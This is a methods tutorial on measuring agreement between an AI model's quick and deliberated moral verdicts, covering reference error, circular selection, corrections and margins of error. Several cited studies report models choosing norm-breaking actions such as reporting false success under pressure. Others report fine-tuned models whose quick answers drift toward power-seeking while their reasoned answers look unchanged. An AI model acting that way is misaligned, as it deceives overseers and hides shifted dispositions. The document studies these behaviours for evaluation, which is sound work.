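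Assumptions about ambiguous answers can change which model looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five AI judges with people who had rated online comments for toxicity. Some raters had chosen a category that covered both "not toxic" and "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how many of them would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched people's decisions best. When they assumed 30%, Claude matched 55% of the decisions and Mistral Small matched 84%.

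Keeping the whole distribution preserves the most information, but when the reference is evenly divided, a model that answers at random gets a perfect score. The score also doesn't measure whether the model tells users that the case is close.

### Testing whether the quick answer expresses doubt

The remaining option is to record "no settled verdict" as the reference and check whether the quick answer expresses doubt. A good reason to want doubt is that a person who knew they would reach the opposite conclusion half the time they thought about a case should not be confident in either conclusion. Under a similar rule in Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI that finds too much spread or muddle "does not guess", but leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down safely.

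The evaluator has to offer doubt as an explicit option. Radharapu and colleagues found in early tests that GPT-4o often picked a side when the prompt didn't mention a neutral answer. The format can also produce neutral verdicts. The model was extremely neutral when it judged one-word answers instead of short arguments, apparently because there was so little to judge.

To test for this, the evaluator can add the option "could reasonably go either way" to the quick prompt for all 200 questions. Including the settled questions matters, because a model that always chose the new option would look perfect on the split ones. The radiology guide recommends a three-by-three table when both the test and the reference can be unclear, and the same layout works here:

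| Reference | Quick: "permissible" | Quick: "not permissible" | Quick: "either way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible (90) | 84 | 2 | 4 |
| Not permissible (60) | 3 | 54 | 3 |
| No settled verdict (50) | 20 | 12 | 18 |

In this invented example, the model expresses doubt on 18 of the 50 questions (36%) on which its deliberation is split, and on 5% of the settled ones. It therefore distinguishes close cases from settled ones to some extent, but it still gives firm answers to the other 32 split questions.

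Doubt is not always the best answer to a contested question. Radharapu and colleagues point out that laws on alcohol differ around the world, and that developers in a given region will probably want their model to take a particular position. Developers may therefore intend a low rate of doubt on such questions.

For most purposes, the best default is to record "no settled verdict" and keep the counts. Accepting either answer is reasonable if both are described as defensible in the deliberated runs. Whatever the choice, the evaluator should write down the rule, including the number of runs and the definition of a split, before seeing any quick verdicts. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* similarly require dental researchers to describe how they handled ambiguous results, including those of the reference test.

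The report should then give the size of each group of questions and the agreement on it. A reader can work out all three of Model A's scores from "96% on 150 settled questions and 60% on 50 split ones", but can't work out the other two from any one score.

### Choosing the split questions with separate runs

An evaluator who uses the same runs to identify split questions and to measure them will see changes that never happened. For example, suppose there are many questions like *Letter*, each with a true share of 0.70, and the evaluator calls a question split if five quick runs divide 3–2 in either direction. Each question then has a 44% chance of being called split.

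Five runs form ten pairs, and in a 3–2 split only four of those pairs agree. The evaluator then turns on reasoning and draws five new runs on the split questions. Any two runs on *Letter* agree 58% of the time, so even if reasoning has no effect, an average of 5.8 pairs will agree, and agreement will appear to have risen by almost half. On the questions where the first five runs were unanimous, the same rerun will make agreement appear to have fallen from 10 pairs to 5.8.

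This is *regression to the mean*. Cases that look extreme on one measurement are partly extreme by chance, and the chance part doesn't carry over to the next measurement. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, simulated 200 people with two test scores each, correlated at 0.28. The lowest quarter on one test averaged 1.31 standard deviations below the mean on it, but only 0.34 below on the other. In general, the expected distance from the mean on the second measurement is the distance on the first multiplied by the correlation, so noisier measurements produce a larger false change.

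*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) calls the wider error *circular analysis*, which means using the same data first to choose what to study and then to draw conclusions about it. In the paper's example, researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons. They then group the neurons by their activity before the treatment, and an effect appears.

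Madur's disputed scenarios carry this risk because Madur picked them for disagreement among the models' quick verdicts, then used the same verdicts as the baseline for measuring the effect of reasoning. On these 21 scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten, a total gain of about 27 pairs. On the other 79 scenarios, four new dissents each broke four pairs, a total loss of 16. Over all 100 scenarios, the average rose only from about 9.0 to 9.1.

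Regression to the mean would produce a rise where the models had disagreed and a fall where they had agreed. Reasoning could produce the same pattern if it helped on contested cases and occasionally led a model to a wrong verdict on easy ones. Repeated runs rarely gave different verdicts, so chance probably explains only part of the rise. But the few scenarios where verdicts varied may well have been mostly disputed ones, and the published comparison can't separate the two explanations. Madur recommends that a follow-up study fix its set of hard cases in advance.

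The remedy is to select the questions with one set of runs and measure them with another. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this when they tested whether a model's uncertainty about a post predicted how often edits would flip its verdict. They measured uncertainty from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1. The correlation was between 0.23 and 0.49, depending on the model, and noise shared by the two measurements can't have inflated it.

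In Madur's design, this would have required three more quick runs of each scenario on each model. The whole experiment cost about $30, so the extra runs would have cost less than $15. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen ran at temperature zero, so their selection runs would also have needed a higher temperature or a different wording.

An evaluator who already has 200 deliberated runs per question can divide them at random into two halves, use one half to decide which questions are split, and use the other to estimate the shares for scoring. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the runs. To test whether reasoning settles questions on which the quick verdicts were divided, the evaluator also needs two separate batches of quick runs, one to find those questions and one as the baseline.

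## Scoring quick verdicts against an uncertain reference

The simplest score is the percentage of settled questions on which the quick verdict matches the reference. Chance errors in the reference usually lower this score, as they did with the one-run key for *Letter*. An evaluator who knows how often the reference is wrong can estimate what the score would be without those errors.

### Correcting for reference error

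Let *a* be the true agreement, meaning the probability that a quick verdict matches the majority verdict of unlimited runs. Let *e* be the reference error. With two possible answers, a quick verdict can match the estimated reference in two ways. Both can be the true majority verdict, or both can miss it, in which case they must be the same wrong answer. If the errors are independent, then

observed agreement = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

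With *a* = 0.90 and *e* = 0.10, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A model that truly agrees with its own reflection 90% of the time appears to agree only 82% of the time. Solving for *a* gives the correction:

*a* = (observed agreement − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

Here that is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90 again. (With three or more answers, two misses may differ, so the second term in the first formula has to be multiplied by the chance that they coincide.)

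To estimate *e*, the evaluator can draw a hundred fresh runs for each question in a random sample and count how often the new majority verdict differs from the original.

The formula comes from medicine, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. A test's *sensitivity* is the chance that a sick person tests positive, and its *specificity* is the chance that a healthy person tests negative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general version, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

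true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Setting both sensitivity and specificity to 1 − *e* gives the correction above.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the estimator to AI judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. In its main example, the judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. It therefore overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time, and understates it for better models. Correcting for this requires human-labelled answers, and in one case about 200 were needed for an interval less than 10 points wide, even with unlimited test data. With a deliberation-based reference, the evaluator can estimate the error from more runs instead of human labels, because the target is what the model would output over unlimited runs.

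The correction divides by 1 − 2*e*, so it becomes unstable as the reference gets worse. For a single run on *Letter*, *e* is 0.30 and the divisor is 0.40, so a 5-point error in the observed agreement becomes a 12.5-point error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can reverse a comparison between two models. On a set of biology questions, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 when it marked Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 when it marked Gemma 3's. Using the judge's error rates on one model to correct both models' scores can then produce a confident result in the wrong direction. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore estimate *e* separately for each.

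### When errors cluster or are shared

The formula assumes that reference errors are no more common on questions the quick verdict gets wrong. In practice they will be more common there, because close questions cause both kinds of error.

Suppose that 150 of 200 questions are easy and 50 are close. The reference and the quick verdict each differ from the true majority 2% of the time on the easy questions and 34% of the time on the close ones. The averages are the same as before, with a true agreement of 0.90 and a reference error of 0.10. But the observed agreement is now 0.858, which the formula corrects to 0.948, almost 5 points too high.

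Correcting each group separately solves the problem. The observed agreement is 0.961 on the easy questions and 0.551 on the close ones, and the formula corrects these to the true values, 0.98 and 0.66. As with split questions, the evaluator should use separate runs to sort the questions into groups.

Quick and deliberated verdicts can also share errors for reasons other than difficulty. Suppose the reference is meant to average over twelve wordings, but the evaluator uses only one for both kinds of verdict. If that wording pushes the model towards "not permissible", both verdicts may differ from the majority verdict across all twelve. The verdicts can also share errors if the evaluator takes the "quick" verdict from the opening of a deliberated run.

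Suppose the quick verdicts' true agreement is 90% and the reference errs on 10% of questions. In the worst case, both err on the same questions, so the observed agreement is 100% and the formula returns an impossible 112.5%. If their errors never coincide, the observed agreement is 80% and the formula returns 87.5%.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) simulated a new test scored against an imperfect one and compared two corrections. When the two tests' errors were independent, the better correction recovered the new test's accuracy, although it could return values below 0 or above 1 if the disease was very rare or very common. When the errors were dependent, both corrections failed. The corrections also gave very different results in one of the paper's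 clinical examples, where a cell test scored against biopsies had a sensitivity of 65% before correction, 89% with one method and 50% with the other.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example of how dependence between two tests' errors makes a new test look more accurate than it is. The new test detects 80% of cases, and the reference test detects only half but never gives a false alarm. If the tests' errors are independent, the new test finds 80% of the cases the reference found, which is its true sensitivity. If the tests have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick, it finds 96% of those cases, because both tests are detecting the easy ones.

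Agreement with the reference can overstate the accuracy of quick verdicts, because the two may share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. As a result, using one model's answers as the key inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same developer. A model's quick and deliberated settings are more closely related than two models from the same developer, so the inflation could well be larger.

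Adding other models to the reference would help less than adding the same number of independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges carried about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one.

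### Building the reference twice

A check that depends less on these assumptions is to build the reference twice from separate runs and measure how often the two versions agree. This *self-agreement* shows how much disagreement to expect from chance alone.

If two references each have an error of *e* and all questions are equally hard, they agree with probability 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*). With *e* = 0.10, that is 82%, the same as the quick verdicts' observed agreement with the reference in the first example. A second round of deliberation would therefore differ from the first as often as the quick verdicts do, so the reference is too noisy to distinguish the two. An evaluator who saw only the quick score could not tell this, and might conclude that deliberation changes 18% of verdicts.

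The comparison also works when errors cluster. In the example with 150 easy and 50 close questions, the self-agreement and the quick verdicts' agreement are both 85.8%. This correctly shows that the quick verdicts miss the true majority as often as the reference does, while the correction formula made them look better.

The evaluator can also estimate the reference error from a self-agreement of *r*, using the formula (1 − √(2*r* − 1))/2. For 82% this gives 0.10. For the clustered example the formula gives only 0.077, although the true average is 0.10, so the evaluator should again apply it to easy and close questions separately. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes a similar method for medical tests that experts interpret. The method estimates how unreliable the experts are from repeated readings of the same data, and uses this estimate to correct the test's sensitivity and specificity.

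The two references need the same number of runs. If the wordings are a sample, each reference also needs its own separately drawn wordings. Splitting 40 stored runs in half gives the self-agreement of a 20-run reference, which will be lower than that of a 40-run reference.

Self-agreement also limits the highest possible score. Reblitz-Richardson planned to accept a one-letter readout of a model's choice only if it matched the model's sampled answers on at least 80% of scenarios. The sampled answers varied so much that even a perfect readout would have matched only 62% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B failed the planned threshold with 69% and 77% in two versions of the check, then passed a lower threshold that Reblitz-Richardson set after seeing the results. It is better to calculate the highest possible match rate before setting a threshold.

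The same idea works for whole scores. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls it a *null test*. Two samples from an unchanged model should show no difference. Forty model versions each answered a set of questions twice, about whether a model would seek more resources or power than its task needs. Two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

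Kaplan then used the test to compare quick and deliberated answers. A small Qwen model was fine-tuned on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, it gave the desired answer only 1.2 points less often than a version trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the difference was 30 points. The test's questions concern the model's own conduct rather than moral dilemmas in general, but the result shows that deliberated answers can look unchanged when the quick ones have shifted a lot.

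### Moral judgment against action

Reblitz-Richardson's October 2026 study combines most of these checks. The reference is the model's reasoned judgment of what someone such as Dana, the hospital employee, should do, and the quick verdict is the single letter the model gives when choosing in that person's place.

Reblitz-Richardson tested a model on scenarios with five kinds of pressure, such as an incentive to report false success or to favour one's own group. The model judged each scenario once with the most likely token at every step and eight more times with random sampling. It also acted in each scenario 32 times, with the options reshuffled each time. Reblitz-Richardson counted a gap between judgment and action when the model's judgment was stable and named an acceptable option, but the model chose the option that broke a moral norm in most of the 32 trials.

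The reference was noisy. Rewording the third-person question changed OLMo-3's judgment on 30% of scenarios. Many of these changes involved a neutral option, such as asking for an extension, and only 20% of judgments switched between breaking the norm and not breaking it. Of the 208 scenarios in the four main families, 74 had no stable judgment, because the model's first judgment was not the majority among the eight samples. Reblitz-Richardson left those scenarios out because they can't show a contradiction.

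An unstable reference can produce a gap by itself, so the study pairs each scenario with a *matched null*, a twin that keeps the options but replaces the incentive with something mundane. The twin of Dana's scenario has no bonus and no threat to anyone's job. Any gap on the twins must come from noise, the change of viewpoint or the lack of reasoning before acting, so only the amount by which the gap on the original scenarios exceeds the gap on their twins counts as an effect of pressure.

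The study also needed a *positive control*, because a test that finds no gap may just be unable to detect one. In this condition, the system prompt instructed the model to take the norm-breaking option.

Reblitz-Richardson measured the gap between how the model acts and how it judges in two ways. The majority readout is the fraction of scenarios with a gap. The probability readout is the probability of the norm-breaking option when the model acts minus its probability when the model judges. It uses the model's token probabilities, so it doesn't lose information by rounding each scenario to a majority.

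| OLMo-3 | Majority readout | Probability readout |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure removed | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Under pressure | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Ordered to break the norm | 0.58 | 0.60 |

At least half of the apparent gap is therefore present without any pressure, so an evaluator who reported only the 0.19 would have greatly overstated the incentive's effect.

To test whether the rest came from a noisy reference, Reblitz-Richardson compared each scenario with its twin at three levels of strictness. Level 0 uses the original wording and requires a stable judgment. Level 1 also requires a majority of four wordings to agree on whether the judged option breaks the norm. Level 2 requires all four wordings to produce the same option. The table gives the excess over the twins, with 95% intervals.

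| Level | Majority readout | Scenarios | Probability readout | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.19) | 100 | 0.054 (0.021 to 0.086) | 136 |
| 1 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.21) | 92 | 0.063 (0.030 to 0.096) | 127 |
| 2 | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.23) | 43 | 0.079 (0.029 to 0.128) | 67 |

If reference noise had caused the excess, the excess should have shrunk as the reference became stricter. It grew slightly on the probability readout, although the intervals overlap too much to be sure of the increase. The majority readout is inconclusive at every level. Pressure probably has a small effect on OLMo-3, but almost all the evidence for it comes from the probability readout.

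Reblitz-Richardson's choice of scenarios also favours a gap, because a scenario qualified only if OLMo-3 broke the norm in at least 15% of its actions. When each of five models was screened in a similar way, all five showed an excess. Applying the same screen to the twins showed how much of this excess came from selection. Tulu 3's excess of 0.051 and GPT-OSS-20B's excess disappeared, and Qwen2.5's became too uncertain to interpret. OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 kept theirs. Without any screen, on all 586 scenarios, these two again showed a small excess (0.018 and 0.028), and the other three showed none above about 0.02. The positive control moved every model by at least 0.50, so the test would have detected a large gap in any of them. Tulu 3 and Llama-3.1 start from the same pretrained weights, so the later stages of training affect whether a model has this gap.

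The viewpoint changes along with the deliberation. In another part of the study, OLMo-3 also had to judge with a single letter, so neither answer involved written reasoning. The gap under pressure on the same 136 scenarios was then 0.084, compared with 0.18 for the reasoned judgment. The change in viewpoint may therefore account for nearly half of the 0.18 gap.

The earlier test, in which the model either reasoned about the stakes or restated the situation before acting, isolates deliberation better. Reblitz-Richardson repeated it on the twins. The norm-breaking action was 73% as likely after reasoning as after restatement in OLMo-3, and 32% as likely in Llama-3.1. These ratios are almost the same as under pressure, so reasoning seems to reduce norm-breaking by about the same proportion with or without an incentive.

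A quick verdict can differ from the reasoned one without being wrong. In a separate set of scenarios, following an approval rule would harm an absent third party. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect that person in 140 of 258 scenarios without reasoning and in 65 with reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson, the only human reviewer, chose to protect the third party in nine of the ten scenarios he checked.

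### A margin of error for the whole score

Even with a perfect reference, the score is uncertain because it depends on which questions were sampled. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score *s* on *n* questions as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For 90% agreement on 200 questions, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way.

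The *n* here is the number of questions, not calls. If the evaluator drew 20 quick verdicts per question and entered 4,000 into the formula, the margin would shrink to 0.9 points. That is too small, because 20 answers to *Letter* are little evidence of how the model handles other dilemmas. Treating related questions as independent can also make the margin too small. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Versions of a dilemma that differ only in a person's age or nationality should therefore count as one unit.

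The safest method is to resample whole questions, as in the test of the reasoning budget, keeping each question's runs and wordings together. The middle 95% of the scores recomputed from these resamples gives the interval. Huang resampled dilemmas this way, and Kaplan resampled 30 questions per topic rather than their 180 paraphrases.

Extra quick verdicts on each question reduce the part of the variance that comes from the model's own randomness. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second answer per question cuts the total variance by a third and four answers cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that an evaluator can ignore the variance between questions if they care only about these particular questions, which is rarely the case.

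To compare two models, the evaluator should average the differences between their scores on each question. Suppose model A's quick verdicts match its reference on 180 of 200 questions and model B's match on 172, with 14 questions where only A's match and 6 where only B's do. A then scores 4 points higher, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a margin of 6.4 points.

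Pairing can help much more when each model answers every question several times. Wang estimates that on a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by 11 points for a significant result if each answers every question once and the analysis ignores pairing. The estimate falls to 2 to 4 points if the analysis averages repeated answers and uses paired differences.

It is also useful to report the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. Kaplan uses 2.8 standard errors, because a test at the 5% level will detect a true difference of that size 80% of the time. For models A and B that is about 6 points, so finding no significant difference wouldn't rule out a difference of 4 points.

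Shared random seeds can make an interval too narrow. A seed is the number that determines a program's random draws. In part of Reblitz-Richardson's study, the first run of every scenario used the same stream of random numbers, the second run used another, and so on, so an unusual stream could affect many scenarios at once. Resampling both the scenarios and the run numbers accounted for this and widened the intervals by 10% to 48%. The lower end of the main majority-readout interval fell from 0.02 to 0.00. Giving each question its own seeds avoids the problem.

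Correcting for reference error widens the margin further. With an observed agreement of 82% on 200 questions and a known reference error of 10%, the corrected score is 90%, but its margin is 6.7 points rather than 4. If the evaluator estimated the reference error by checking 100 questions, the margin grows to about 9 points. If the reference uses only one wording but the result is meant to apply to other wordings, the variance between wordings widens the margin again. Messing found that leaving out variation between prompts and judges made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications.

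### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret a score or repeat the test:

- the model version, the dates, and the settings for the quick and deliberated verdicts, including the reasoning tokens the model used
- the wordings and answer formats, and whether they were the same for both kinds of verdict
- the number of runs per question, the stopping rule, if any, and the percentage of runs that finished
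- the rule for split questions, when the evaluator chose it, and the results on those questions
- the observed agreement before any correction, with the number of questions
- the reference's self-agreement and estimated error, for easy and close questions separately
- the corrected score, if there is one, and the assumptions behind it
- a 95% interval that treats questions as the unit, and how the evaluator set the random seeds
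- a null test, a positive control and the smallest detectable difference
- the verdict counts for each question and wording, so that others can score them differently.

For the positive control, the evaluator can instruct the model to reverse its quick verdicts on a sample of questions. If the score hardly falls, either the prompt or the software that reads the answers is faulty.

### The calculation on the running example

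Suppose separate runs have correctly sorted the earlier set of 180 dilemmas like *Spare Key*, 15 like *Letter* and 5 like *Diary*, and the evaluator reports the 5 split questions on their own. If the quick verdicts match the true majority on 174 of the 180 easy questions and 9 of the 15 close ones, the true agreement is 183/195, or 93.8%.

The table shows what the evaluator would see on average with references of different sizes. The last column applies the correction to all 195 questions at once.

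| Runs per question | Reference error | Quick verdicts agree with reference | Second reference agrees with first | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 89.1% | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 92.9% | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 93.8% | 99.3% | 94.1% |

With one run per question, a second reference disagrees with the first more often than the quick verdicts do, so the evaluator can't detect any effect of deliberation. The effect is clear with 15 runs. The corrected score is too high in every row because the errors cluster on the close questions. Correcting the two groups separately would give 93.8% in every row.

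Now suppose the evaluator builds two references with 15 runs each and gets typical results:

1. The quick verdicts match the first reference on 174 of the 180 easy questions and 9 of the 15 close ones. The observed agreement is 93.8%.
2. The second reference matches the first on all 180 easy questions and 14 of the 15 close ones, so its self-agreement is 99.5%.
3. The quick verdicts disagree with the first reference on 12 questions, and the second reference disagrees with it on 1 other question. The paired difference is 11/195, or 5.6 points, with a margin of 3.5 points. Chance in the reference is therefore unlikely to explain the quick verdicts' disagreement.
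4. One disagreement in 15 implies a reference error of about 3.5% on the close questions. The correction raises their agreement from 60% to 60.7% and the overall score from 93.8% to 93.9%, so it hardly matters here.
5. The 95% margin for the observed score is 3.4 points, which gives an interval of about 90% to 97%.

Agreement is 96.7% on the easy questions and 60% on the close ones. The set has only 15 close questions, so the 95% interval for the 60% runs from 36% to 80%. More runs would barely narrow it. To estimate that figure to within 10 points, the evaluator would need about 92 close questions, six times as many.
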